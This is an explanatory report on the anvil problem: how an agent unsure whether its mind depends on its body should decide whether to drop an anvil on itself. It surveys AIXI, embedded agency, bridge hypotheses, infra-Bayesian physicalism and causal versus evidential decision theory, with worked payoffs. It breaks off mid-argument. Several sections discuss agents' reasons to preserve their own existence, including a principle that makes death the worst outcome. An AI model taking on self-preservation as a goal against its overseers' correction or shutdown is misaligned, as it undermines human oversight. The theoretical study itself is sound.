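# How to act when unsure whether one's mind is separate from one's body

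## The problem and the ideas it rests on

The anvil case is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. An agent, which may be a person or a machine, has an anvil and is curious what would happen if it dropped the anvil on its own body or on the computer that appears to run its mind. The choice is hard because the agent does not know how far its mind depends on its body, if at all.

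The *dualist hypothesis* is that the agent's mind is separate from its body, so its choices enter the world from outside and bodily damage cannot alter them. The *physicalist hypothesis* is that the mind is a physical process, so its choices follow from the same laws as everything else and bodily damage can alter or end them. If dualism is true, dropping the anvil damages only the agent's body, and the agent learns what that is like. If physicalism is true, the anvil destroys the agent's mind, and the agent learns nothing. An agent certain of dualism therefore has a reason to drop the anvil, while one certain of physicalism has a strong reason to put it down safely. An agent that gives some credence to each hypothesis needs a way to take both into account when it acts.

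The example began as a criticism of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an idealised agent. *Anvil Problem*, an entry on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), credits it to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who claimed that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". Researchers dispute whether AIXI would do so, but any agent that is unsure what it is faces the same choice.

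### Players and inhabitants

In *Disembodied Souls Are People, Too*, Huemer distinguishes property dualism, on which a person is one thing with both mental and physical properties, from substance dualism, on which mind and body are two things and either could exist without the other. Even substance dualism does not guarantee that experience continues after the anvil lands. Huemer believes that souls outlive their bodies, but he also thinks that a soul without a body is unconscious, that memories are stored in the brain and decay with it, and that the wait for the next body might last a googolplex of years. An agent with such a soul would still have good reason to avoid the anvil. The dualist hypothesis must therefore include a mind that goes on perceiving and choosing when the body is gone.

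Bourget and Chalmers' *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* asked 1785 English-speaking philosophers for their views on 100 questions. According to Conscience and Consciousness' *Materialism Remains the Majority View…But Only Just!* (2021), a blog post about the results, 51.9% accept or lean towards physicalism about the mind and 32.1% towards non-physicalism, and roughly three quarters of the non-physicalists are dualists. Informed people evidently disagree about what minds are. But the dualists include anyone who thinks that experience is non-physical and still stops when the brain does, so the share who would expect their experience to survive the anvil is probably a good deal smaller.

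*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the dualist hypothesis with Alexei, a person playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game and nothing in it can reach his brain. He can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging.

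The other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She is made of the same stuff as her surroundings and is smaller than they are, so she cannot hold a complete model of them. She can change her own workings, and so can other things. An anvil can kill her, whereas an anvil in Alexei's game is only a picture. Her choice is also a fact about her world, which makes it unclear what it means for her to "choose" the best of several acts when she will perform only one.

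Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" to describe how theorists model them, without claiming that souls exist. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) use the word in the same way in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. They observe that the dualistic model is accurate for a chess program but often false for an agent computed by its own environment. In the anvil case, the agent does not know whether it is Alexei or Emmy.

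### Acts, percepts and credences

Everitt and his co-authors divide an agent's life into steps. At step t the agent performs an *act*, a_t, and then receives a *percept*, e_t. A percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. The *history* is the sequence of acts and percepts so far, a_1, e_1, a_2, e_2 and so on. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next act for every possible history. In the anvil case the acts are "drop" and "refrain", and the percept is whatever the agent experiences next, if it experiences anything.

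A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. *Bayesian updating* is the standard way to revise credences. The agent multiplies its credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the new percept under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in each hypothesis and receives a percept that had probability 0.6 under physicalism and 0.2 under dualism. The products are 0.3 and 0.1, so the new credence in physicalism is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. A percept that was equally probable under both would have left the credences unchanged.

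Dropping an anvil on itself is an unusual way for an agent to test whether its mind is separate from its body. If the agent goes on perceiving, it has strong evidence for dualism. But if physicalism is true, it perceives nothing afterwards and no longer exists to update its beliefs.

To decide how to act based on credences, the agent needs *expected value*, the average value of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The probabilities have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to treat passing as settled when studying makes it more likely.

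### Causes and evidence

Decision theorists have argued for half a century over how the probabilities should depend on the act. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that an agent should judge an act by what the act would cause. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that an agent should judge an act by what the agent would expect on learning that it had acted that way. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe the evidential choice as the act that would be the best news.

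The two views usually agree. The standard example of a case where they disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already predicted the agent's choice, and has put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

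Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and taking both is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000, so the agent takes one. With these prizes, EDT favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Under CDT, the agent reasons that the million is either already in the box or not, and that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way, so the agent takes both. Philosophers disagree about which choice is right. Everitt and his co-authors cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

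The formal difference between EDT and CDT is small. Let s be a hidden fact that the act a cannot affect, such as the contents of the box. Under EDT the agent weighs each possible s by P(s | a), its probability given that the agent does a, while under CDT the agent uses P(s). Theorists write the causal probability of a percept e as P(e | do(a)), the probability of e if an outside intervention set the act to a without changing any of the act's causes.

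In the anvil case, the hidden fact is whether the agent's mind is separate from its body. No act can change that fact, but an act could still be evidence about it, because under physicalism a physical mechanism produces the act, and some mechanisms are more likely than others to drop anvils on themselves.

### AIXI

Most of the formal work on agents of this sort starts from AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presents it as an agent that tries to maximise its total reward over a fixed lifetime in an environment it does not know. It therefore considers every computable environment at once. Each candidate is a program that takes the agent's acts as input and gives percepts as output. AIXI chooses an act in three stages:

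1. It gives each program q the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for more.
2. It discards every program that, given the acts so far, would have produced percepts other than the ones that arrived.
3. For each policy it adds up the future rewards that the surviving programs would pay, each multiplied by its weight. It performs the first act of the best policy, receives a percept, and starts again.

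A toy version has three programs, of 9, 10 and 12 bits. If the history contradicts the 9-bit program, its weight drops to zero, even though it is the simplest. The 10-bit program has four times the weight of the 12-bit one, so after rescaling their weights are 80% and 20%. Hutter traces the procedure's two halves to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis consistent with the evidence, and to Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

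*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though another agent may do better in any single environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly.

AIXI is also an Alexei. Every program in its mixture takes AIXI's acts as inputs and predicts only percepts. A program can represent a world in which the screen goes dark and the reward stays at zero after an anvil falls, but no program can represent a change in how AIXI picks its acts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore describe it as a Cartesian dualist, because it acts on its environment from outside and nothing in that environment can overwrite its policy. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that, as a result, AIXI could learn to predict the readings of a sensor pointed at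 the cells that store its memories and still be confident that damage to its body could never corrupt those memories.

Meulemans and his co-authors build an agent that is more like Emmy. It assigns credence to whole universes, each of which contains the agent, and it predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Its design assumes from the start that the agent is part of the world, just as AIXI's assumes that the agent is outside it. An agent that is unsure which assumption is true of it would have to allow for both.

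### The case in numbers

To make the problem definite, the later calculations all use a set of payoffs invented for this report. Let p be the agent's credence in physicalism, so that 1 − p is its credence in dualism.

| | Dualism true (credence 1 − p) | Physicalism true (credence p) |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 10 | 10 |
| Drop the anvil | 11 | 0 |

Refraining is worth 10 whichever view is true, since life goes on as before. If dualism is true, dropping the anvil is worth 11, the same 10 plus 1 for satisfied curiosity. This generously assumes that the mind does just as well without the body. If physicalism is true, dropping it is worth 0, because experience and reward both end.

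Neither act is better in both columns, so the agent cannot settle the matter by noticing that one of them wins whatever the truth is. It is tempting to multiply each payoff by its credence and add. But that sum takes for granted that p is the same number in both rows, that the agent is equally free to pick either row in both columns, and that the 0 belongs on the same scale as the 10 and the 11. An agent, or whoever designs it, has to reach a view on each of these points and on some others:

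- how to state the two hypotheses so that both give probabilities to the same percepts, without which no experience could favour either;
- what the agent controls under each hypothesis, given that under physicalism its choice is itself a physical event with physical causes;
- which rule to use for combining the hypotheses, since averaging by credence is only the most familiar one;
- whether the agent's own acts should count as evidence about which hypothesis is true, and if so, whether that includes an act it is still only considering;
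- what value to put on the destruction of the body, and why it should be 0;
- how the agent can find out whether its mind depends on its body by some means that leaves it able to use the answer.

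## Stating the two hypotheses so that they can be compared

In their usual forms, the dualist and physicalist hypotheses are hard to compare because they assign probabilities to different events. A dualist hypothesis assigns probabilities only to percepts, given the acts, while a physicalist hypothesis assigns probabilities to both percepts and acts.

### Two forms and two conversions

Wyeth and Hutter write a dualist hypothesis as ν(e || a), the probability that the environment ν produces the percepts e_1, e_2 and so on if the agent performs the acts a_1, a_2 and so on. The double bar marks the acts as inputs. For any fixed acts, the probabilities of the possible percepts sum to at most 1. The sum over both percepts and acts can be larger. With two acts available, it can reach 2 after a single step.

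A physicalist hypothesis has the joint form ν(a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 …), the probability that the whole history occurs. The probabilities of all histories of a given length sum to at most 1, so making one act more probable leaves less probability for the others.

In both forms the total may be less than 1, which makes ν a *semimeasure* rather than an ordinary probability distribution. Wyeth and Hutter allow this because the interaction may stop after finitely many steps, for example if an anvil crushes the agent.

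They also define two functions that convert one form into the other. The function *env* takes a joint hypothesis, keeps the factors for the percepts and discards the factors for the acts. For two steps:

env(ν)(e_1 e_2 || a_1 a_2) = ν(e_1 | a_1) × ν(e_2 | a_1 e_1 a_2)

The function *dual* goes the other way. It combines an environment ν with a policy π, which here gives a probability to each act after each history:

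dual(ν, π)(a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2) = π(a_1) × ν(e_1 | a_1) × π(a_2 | a_1 e_1) × ν(e_2 | a_1 e_1 a_2)

### A robot with a hammer

Consider a robot that can either knock on its own casing with a hammer or leave it alone. After each act it sees a picture, which is clear or blurred. Under the physicalist hypothesis:

- an undamaged robot knocks with probability 0.1;
- each knock has a 0.5 chance of damaging the robot's circuits, which blurs the picture for good;
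- the same circuits choose the robot's acts, and a damaged robot knocks with probability 0.7.

The probability that the robot knocks, sees a blur, knocks again and sees another blur is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.035. Applying env removes the 0.1 and the 0.7 and leaves 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the probability of two blurred pictures given two knocks.

Under the dualist hypothesis, a knock has the same chance of permanently blurring the picture, but it damages only the camera. The robot's choices come from somewhere the hammer cannot reach. The probability of two blurred pictures given two knocks is again 0.5. The two hypotheses give the same probability to every series of pictures, whatever the robot does, so a robot that compared them in input form could never learn from its pictures whether the hammer was damaging its mind.

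The joint form separates the two hypotheses, but the dualist hypothesis needs a policy before it can be written in that form. One candidate is the undamaged robot's habit of knocking 10% of the time. Another is to give every act the same probability, which Wyeth and Hutter mention as a simple default.

| Hypothesis | Two blurs, given two knocks | Knock, blur, knock, blur |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalist | 0.5 | 0.035 |
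| Dualist, knocking 10% of the time | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Dualist, both acts equally likely | 0.5 | 0.125 |

With the 10% habit, the physicalist hypothesis makes this history seven times as probable as the dualist one does. With equal probabilities, the dualist hypothesis makes it more than three times as probable as the physicalist one does. The two rows differ only in the policy paired with the dualist hypothesis, which was never part of the hypothesis itself. Whether the robot should count its own acts as evidence at all depends on its rule for weighting the hypotheses, which is a separate choice.

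### What the conversions lose

An agent's beliefs are dualist when they treat its policy and its environment as independent. Writing a hypothesis in joint form does not make it physicalist, since any joint hypothesis that gives every history some probability splits into a policy and an environment, which dual recombines. Wyeth and Hutter express independence with a mixture of all pairs of policies and environments, in which each pair's weight is the policy's weight times the environment's. In that mixture, the agent's habits give no evidence about what sort of world it is in, and env turns the mixture back into AIXI's mixture, up to a constant factor. Under physicalism, one mechanism may produce both acts and percepts, as the robot's damaged circuits do, so the habits can be informative.

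Sometimes env is undefined. To find the probability of a percept given "drop", the agent divides the probability of "drop, then that percept" by the probability of "drop". If the physicalist hypothesis describes a machine that is certain to refrain, both probabilities are 0, so the hypothesis doesn't predict what the anvil would do. Wyeth and Hutter avoid this problem by applying env to a mixture in which every history has a positive probability. An agent that converted its physicalist hypotheses one at a time would have to ensure that each one gave every act at least a small probability.

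The division also causes a subtler difficulty. The hypotheses in these mixtures are *lower semicomputable*, meaning that a program can approximate their probabilities from below with estimates that never decrease. When both the top and the bottom of a fraction are rising, the fraction may go up or down, so the converted hypothesis may no longer belong to the class. Wyeth and Hutter point out that machines with a reflective oracle avoid this difficulty because they can compute the conditional probabilities directly. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device.

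Also, env does not distinguish causes from symptoms. Suppose a loose wire makes a robot more likely to knock and also blurs its picture. After the conversion, knocking raises the probability of a blur, just as it would if the hammer caused the blur. That is acceptable under EDT but a mistake under CDT.

### Which part of the world is the agent?

Even the joint form describes the world in terms of acts and percepts, while a physical theory describes only the states of particles or fields. To test such a theory against its experience, an agent needs a belief about which physical things make up its mind and how their states correspond to what it sees and does. Rob Bensinger, in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, calls such a belief a *bridge hypothesis*.

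His example is Cai, an imaginary agent whose entire experience is a sequence of cyan, yellow and magenta patches. Cai believes that it is the central tile in a three-by-three grid, where every tile is black, white or grey and changes according to the tiles beside it. It takes the colours to be its view of the four tiles it touches. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen so far:

- **Hypothesis A** has a simple bridge. Black tiles look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta. The laws of the grid are complicated: neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but there are further rules and exceptions for tiles caught between others.
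- **Hypothesis B** has simple laws. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades and nothing else ever changes. The bridge has an exception instead, since a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black.

These hypotheses lead Cai to expect different colours in future, so the choice between them matters, and Cai cannot make it from the physics alone. An agent that allows arbitrarily complicated bridges can justify absurd theories. Bensinger's example is a universe that consists of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. An agent that insists on very simple bridges will instead conclude that the world is made of objects shaped just like its own mental states.

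In the anvil case, the important bridge links the agent's mind to its hardware. A robot might be convinced of physicalism and still not know whether it thinks with the computer in its chest or with one in the next room that controls the chest by radio. Let q be the robot's credence, given physicalism, that the machine under the anvil runs its mind. Its credence that the anvil will destroy its mind is then p × q, not p. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.2, that credence is 0.1. The payoff table for the anvil case assumed that q is 1.

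Bensinger argues against trying to settle q by building the right bridge hypothesis into the agent as an axiom. The designers are not certain how the agent's percepts arise from its hardware, and preventing the agent from revising an assumption does not make the assumption true. The hardware may also change during the agent's life. He concludes that the agent must be able to assign probabilities to its bridge hypotheses and revise them like any other belief.

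### When the bridge decides the act

Naturalized induction means assigning probabilities to descriptions of the world when the agent is itself part of that world. Oesterheld (2017), in *Naturalized induction*, argues that this task poses a problem for both causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT).

Some cases are easy. For example, an agent might start with a credence of 0.2 in each of five possible worlds. Two of them contain no agents, and in a third, no agent sees what this agent has just seen. The agent can rule out those three, so its credence in each of the other two rises to 0.5. If only one agent has that observation in each remaining world, and it acts differently in the two, then an agent following EDT will choose the act that goes with the better world.

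All this assumes that the agent can recognise itself in a description made of atoms. A world of rocks clearly does not contain it, but many cases are less clear. Oesterheld gives two in which the answer changes what the agent should do. In both, two similar agents with the same goals are each alone in a room with a button. Pressing the button in room 1 creates 1 unit of value, and pressing the button in room 2 destroys 50. The agent knows that the occupant of room 1 is an instance of itself, but is unsure whether the occupant of room 2 is too. In *One Button Per Agent*, both rooms exist. In *One Button Per World*, the rooms belong to two different possible worlds, only one of which is real.

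The table gives the value of pressing in each case, compared with 0 for refraining. These values hold if the two agents act alike and an agent that might be in either room assigns each room a credence of 0.5.

| | Occupant of room 2 is an instance | Occupant of room 2 is not |
|---|---|---|
| One Button Per Agent, CDT | −24.5: refrain | +1: press |
| One Button Per Agent, EDT | −49: refrain | −49: refrain |
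| One Button Per World, CDT or EDT | −24.5: refrain | +1: press |

An agent that follows EDT avoids the problem when both rooms exist, because pressing would be evidence that the other agent presses too. But EDT does not prevent the problem when only one world is real. If the occupant of room 2 is not an instance of the agent, the agent's own experience rules out the second world, so pressing looks harmless.

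Oesterheld suspects that there is often no fact of the matter about whether a physical process runs a particular algorithm. Two processes can produce the same outputs while running different algorithms. For example, merge sort and insertion sort, two standard ways to sort a list, always return the same list but use quite different steps. If an agent's experience depends on the steps, matching outputs don't establish that two processes are the same agent.

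He gets around the problem by adding to each description of a world a copy of the agent that has no causal contact with anything else. He calls this copy a logical zombie, a term from Benja Fallenstein. The agent then reasons as if it were certainly the zombie. The zombie affects nothing, but its choices are correlated with those of similar agents in the physical world, and under EDT correlation is enough to guide a decision. The agent no longer has to work out which of those physical agents it is.

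This agent can never treat its own existence as evidence. In *One Button Per World*, it refuses to press even when the second world obviously contains no agent that reasons as it does, because it never rules that world out. Oesterheld admits that this is often counterintuitive and is not sure what to make of the proposal. The method is also unavailable under CDT, because the zombie causes nothing and a causal decision theorist who identified with it would be indifferent between all acts.

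He stresses that the zombies are a useful fiction that nobody needs to believe in. Still, the remedy for a problem with physicalist hypotheses is to have the agent imagine itself outside the physical world. An anvil cannot crush a logical zombie, so an agent that reasoned this way would have a reason to avoid the anvil only if it valued something in the physical world, such as the survival of its body.

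### Making the agent part of the computation

A theorist can state every hypothesis in physicalist terms from the start, instead of converting between the two forms. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) does this in two stages. The first considers *space-embedded* agents, whose programs and memories are stored in the environment, although an outside device with unlimited computing power still runs the programs. At each step the agent proposes a program for its next step, and the environment determines which program it actually gets. An anvil can therefore change how the agent chooses. Dualism is the special case in which the environment always returns the proposed program unchanged.

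For *space-time-embedded* agents, they remove the outside device as well, so that the environment both stores the program and runs it. Acts and observations merge into a single sequence, π_1, π_2, π_3 and so on, where each term is the state of the agent at one step. The value of a sequence so far is

V(π_<t) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_<t) × [γ_t u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t)]

The sum runs over the possible next states π_t. The term ρ is the probability that the universe produces that state after the earlier ones, u is the utility of the sequence up to that point, and γ_t is the importance of step t. The best agent is the initial program π_1 that leads to the highest value among programs within some length limit.

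Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a block of cells, and some pattern inside it is its "heart". Utility is 1 at every step on which the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so a good initial program will avoid them. Over ten equally important steps, a program that kept the heart intact throughout would score 10, while one that destroyed its own heart on the third step would score 2.

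A mixture of dualist and physicalist hypotheses needs env or dual before the agent can compare them, and dual needs an invented policy. This framework needs none of these. It also lets us ask formally where the agent ends and the environment begins, or what it means for the agent to die. But the formula for V contains no acts for the agent to choose between, so an agent already holding an anvil has nothing left to decide. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that the only genuine choice is made by the programmers who write π_1, who are also part of the environment.

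The framework also leaves ρ unspecified, and its inventors say they "greatly lack insight into ρ". Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the framework provides no way to calculate ρ from experience, because it makes no assumption about how the agent observes its environment. Wyeth and Hutter similarly think that it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. The objection is especially serious for an agent that is unsure what it is, because dualists and physicalists would disagree about ρ and the agent could not find out who was right.

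Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied a further problem for agents that can rewrite themselves, in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2014). They agree that the framework fits the real world better than the usual separation of agent and environment. However, they use a model based on formal logic to show that if an agent treats its future selves as ordinary parts of the environment, its reasoning may lead it to put off an important task forever. Orseau and Ring avoid such problems by ranking the initial programs from outside and leaving each program to handle self-reference as well as it can.

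### Searching the universe for one's own program

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *infra-Bayesian physicalism* also states every hypothesis in physicalist terms, but it leaves the agent with a policy to choose. In an interview with Filan (2022), *14 – Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy objects to stating hypotheses from the agent's point of view because such a hypothesis has to include both the laws of physics and a translation from those laws into percepts. The laws may be simple, but the translation is extremely complex, which undermines the agent's initial preference for simple hypotheses.

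In her example, somebody covers an AI's camera with a towel, and all its pixels go black. An AI that thinks in terms of percepts might take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever its pixels are all black, because that exception is easy to describe. If describing it took 10 extra bits, AIXI's weighting would give the strange hypothesis 1/1024 of the weight of the ordinary one. A description in terms of particles would have to pick out one particular camera in the whole universe, which would take far more bits. An agent with an anvil has the same problem, because "When the screen goes dark for good, a better life begins" is a short hypothesis when the agent states it in terms of screens.

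Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses describe the universe from a bird's-eye view instead. The agent knows its own source code and looks for where the universe runs it. It then expects to see whatever inputs the code receives there.

The *bridge transform* is the mathematical tool for finding those places. It starts from a joint belief about the outputs of programs and the state of the physical world, and works out which facts about the outputs have affected the physical world. Roughly, the universe is running a program if a different output would have made the world different. Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. The two probabilities differ by 0.7, so the chance that the universe is not running the program is at most 0.3. If the lamp were on with probability 0.5 in either case, that limit would rise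 to 1. In this theory, an agent's death means that nothing in the world depends any longer on what its program would choose, as happens once an anvil has destroyed its computer.

The agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, because with ordinary probabilities the method would imply that more or less every program is always running. The agent judges each policy by the distribution in the set under which that policy does worst, and chooses the policy with the best result. This is the "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory.

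### Can existing be worse than not existing?

The bridge transform can show that the universe is running a program but never that it isn't, because a closer look might always reveal more computations. The agent's preferences therefore have to obey the *monotonicity principle*, which means that running more computations can never make an outcome worse. If an agent cares only about whether it experiences a red room and whether it experiences a green one, experiencing both must be the best outcome and experiencing neither must be the worst, however much the agent dislikes red. For any agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself never makes the outcome worse.

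Such an agent has a strong reason to avoid the anvil, but the principle is hard to accept. Most people can imagine a life worse than death, or a world so bad that it would be better if it did not exist. Kosoy and Appel called this odd when they published the theory in 2021, and they suggested several responses. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, because they did not need to be in order to evolve. The theory may be wrong, or people may have to accept the consequence. They also suggested that what looks like a preference for death could be a belief in some sort of afterlife, since an agent that has never died before cannot be sure that death is the end. A year later, Kosoy still thought that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

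*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025) describes monotonicity as the biggest limitation of the original theory and gives new definitions that do without it. It keeps the view that a thing exists if the universe carries out the right computation, anywhere and in any way. An agent that uses the new definitions can regard some experiences as worse than having no experience.

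In either version, the physical hypothesis determines where the agent is, so the agent has less freedom to rescue a bad theory by choosing a convenient bridge. The agent can also ask how it came to exist, and the theory of evolution counts as an explanation. That question doesn't arise for an agent whose hypotheses begin with its first percept.

The drawback is that the theory has little room for dualism. Kosoy told Filan that an agent can more or less ignore a universe that does not contain it. A physical universe with the agent's mind outside it would be such a universe. Before the agent could take dualism seriously, somebody would have to redescribe the soul as another part of the universe that runs programs, in a place that anvils cannot reach. This translation is reasonable if souls follow computable laws, but many dualists would deny that they do. A mixture that includes hypotheses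 in input form can give those dualists' view some credence, because such hypotheses need not explain where the agent's acts come from.

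## Deciding what the agent controls under each hypothesis

In the payoff table for the anvil case, the agent is equally free to drop the anvil under dualism and physicalism. Some physicalists would object that if physical laws produce everything the body does, the agent does not control whether it drops the anvil. What the agent should do depends heavily on whether they are right.

A *control assumption* is the part of a hypothesis that settles whether, and how, the agent's choice determines what its body does. There are three to consider:

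- *Outside control*: the choice comes from outside the physical world and moves the body. The dualist hypothesis includes this assumption.
- *Physical control*: the choice is a physical event, such as activity in a brain or a processor, and it moves the body.
- *No control*: physics fixes what the body does, whatever the agent chooses.

Physicalism is compatible with both physical control and no control. An agent can easily make the mistake of inferring that its choice makes no difference because the choice is a physical event. It can then have a reason to drop the anvil even when it is almost certain that its mind is physical.

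### How a hypothesis can cancel out

If the agent has no control, there is some probability r that its body will refrain from dropping the anvil. Refraining is worth 10 and destruction is worth 0, so the agent can expect 10r. Choosing to drop the anvil doesn't change r, and neither does choosing to refrain. An agent with credence p in physicalism that takes physicalism to mean no control therefore calculates:

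Value of choosing to drop = 11(1 − p) + 10rp

Value of choosing to refrain = 10(1 − p) + 10rp

The physicalist hypothesis adds 10rp to both options, so it cancels out, and dropping is better by 1 − p for every p below 1. An agent that is 99% sure of physicalism would favour dropping by 0.01, whereas under the original payoff table it would favour refraining by 9.89. Making destruction much worse, say −1,000,000 instead of 0, would not change the comparison, because it would lower the value of both options by the same amount.

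A more careful agent divides its credence in physicalism between having physical control and having none. Suppose its credence is 0.30 in dualism, 0.02 in physicalism with control and 0.68 in physicalism without control. Compared with refraining, dropping gains 1 under dualism, loses 10 under physicalism with control and makes no difference under physicalism without control. The expected gain is 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 and the expected loss is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20. Dropping therefore has the higher expected value by 0.10, even though the agent's total credence in physicalism is 0.70.

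The table below keeps that total at 0.70 and changes only how the agent divides it.

| Physicalism with control | Physicalism without control | Advantage of dropping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | −6.70 |
| 0.68 | 0.02 | −6.50 |
| 0.03 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.68 | +0.10 |
| 0 | 0.70 | +0.30 |

Dropping is the better choice whenever the agent's credence in dualism is more than ten times its credence in physicalism with control. Its credence in having no control doesn't affect this comparison.

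### Acting as if one has control

Natural advice for anyone who doubts their own control is to act as if they have it, since they lose nothing by doing so if they don't. The agent with the anvil would then set aside the hypothesis that it has no control and rescale its other two credences, 0.30 in dualism and 0.02 in physicalism, to sum to 1. This gives 0.9375 for dualism and 0.0625 for physicalism. The original payoff table favours dropping the anvil whenever p, the credence in physicalism, is below 1/11 (about 0.091), so the agent drops it.

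The advice sounds cautious even though it makes an agent that mostly believes in physicalism act like a convinced dualist. Its logic is sound in that an agent's choice can't hurt it if it really has no control. But the advice is dangerous because it relies on the credence of 0.02 in physical control. If the agent should have given physical control 0.04 instead, taking the extra 0.02 from no control, dropping would lose by 0.10.

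The advice also depends on r being the same whatever the agent chooses. That is correct under CDT, since by assumption the choice has no effect on the body, but it may be wrong under EDT. Suppose the agent's choices and its body's movements both come from an earlier event in its circuits, so they usually match even though neither causes the other. Choosing to drop the anvil is then evidence that the body will drop it. If the two match 90% of the time, the expected payoff under no control is 0.1 × 10 = 1 when the agent chooses to drop and 0.9 × 10 = 9 when it chooses to refrain.

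In the three-way case, dropping is then worth 3.30 + 0.68 × 1 = 3.98, and refraining is worth 3.20 + 0.68 × 9 = 9.32. The agent would refrain even at a match rate of 51%. This calculation keeps the agent's credences in the hypotheses fixed, whereas act-conditioned mixing would let the choice change them too.

### Does determinism remove control?

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Someone who accepts it may feel obliged to conclude that they most likely have no control. *Compatibilists* deny that this follows, because they think an agent can control an act that the past made inevitable.

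In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) describes the kind of control that decision theory needs. A hiker at a junction will turn left or right depending on what they believe and want, whereas a person who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground regardless. Roughly, an agent can do something if one of its available decisions would bring it about, and a decision is available if the agent would make it given suitably different beliefs or desires. The hiker's decision can meet this standard even if physics determines it. Schwarz points out that AI researchers routinely apply decision theory to artificial agents whose actions they could predict from the program and its inputs.

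By this standard, a robot holding an anvil usually has control, because it would have put the anvil down if it had cared more about surviving. Physics determines what its arm does, but the robot's choice is one step in that physical process. The no-control hypothesis would be true of a robot whose arm ran off a separate timer, or one that suffered from constant action corruption, meaning interference that makes the body do something other than what the agent chose. A physicalist with no reason to suspect either problem should put nearly all of its credence in physical control. Giving physical control the 0.68 and no control the 0.02 changes the advantage of dropping the anvil from +0.10 to −6.50.

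Not every decision theorist accepts the compatibilist view. According to Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, James Joyce holds that an agent isn't really facing a choice if the past and the laws of nature allow only one act. On this view, the agent should therefore evaluate its options on the assumption that the past and the laws allow more than one act. This is a formal version of the advice to act as if one has control.

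Kment tests Joyce's reasoning with a choice between two bets. A bet on determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise. A bet on indeterminism pays $1 if indeterminism is true and loses $1,000,000 otherwise. Joyce's reasoning seems to favour the bet on indeterminism, because it leaves out the case in which determinism is true. For someone who is 99% sure of determinism, the bet on indeterminism has an expected value of about −$990,000, while the other has an expected value of $990,000. Kment thinks choosing the bet on indeterminism would be a mistake. He also doubts that determinism rules out real decisions, since the past might determine an act by determining that the agent decides to perform it.

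Kment's bet has the same structure as the anvil case under physical control. The agent would win a small prize if an unlikely hypothesis were true and suffer a disaster if the likely one were true. The choice affects the payoff under both hypotheses, so the agent has no good reason to ignore either.

### Bets about the past

Compatibilism gives the agent control in a deterministic world, but it also creates a problem for CDT. CDT judges an act by what it would bring about, so the agent has to consider what would happen if it did something it may not do. McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that, on the standard theory of such "what if" claims, the present of a deterministic world could differ only if the laws of nature were broken or the distant past were different.

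In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Arif Ahmed turns this into a bet. Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets on whether the distant past and the laws of nature determine that she will now lower her hand. She accepts one by raising her hand and the other by lowering it. She believes both that the past and the laws determine her choice and that she chooses freely.

| | The past and laws determine that she lowers her hand | They do not |
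|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Lower her hand | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

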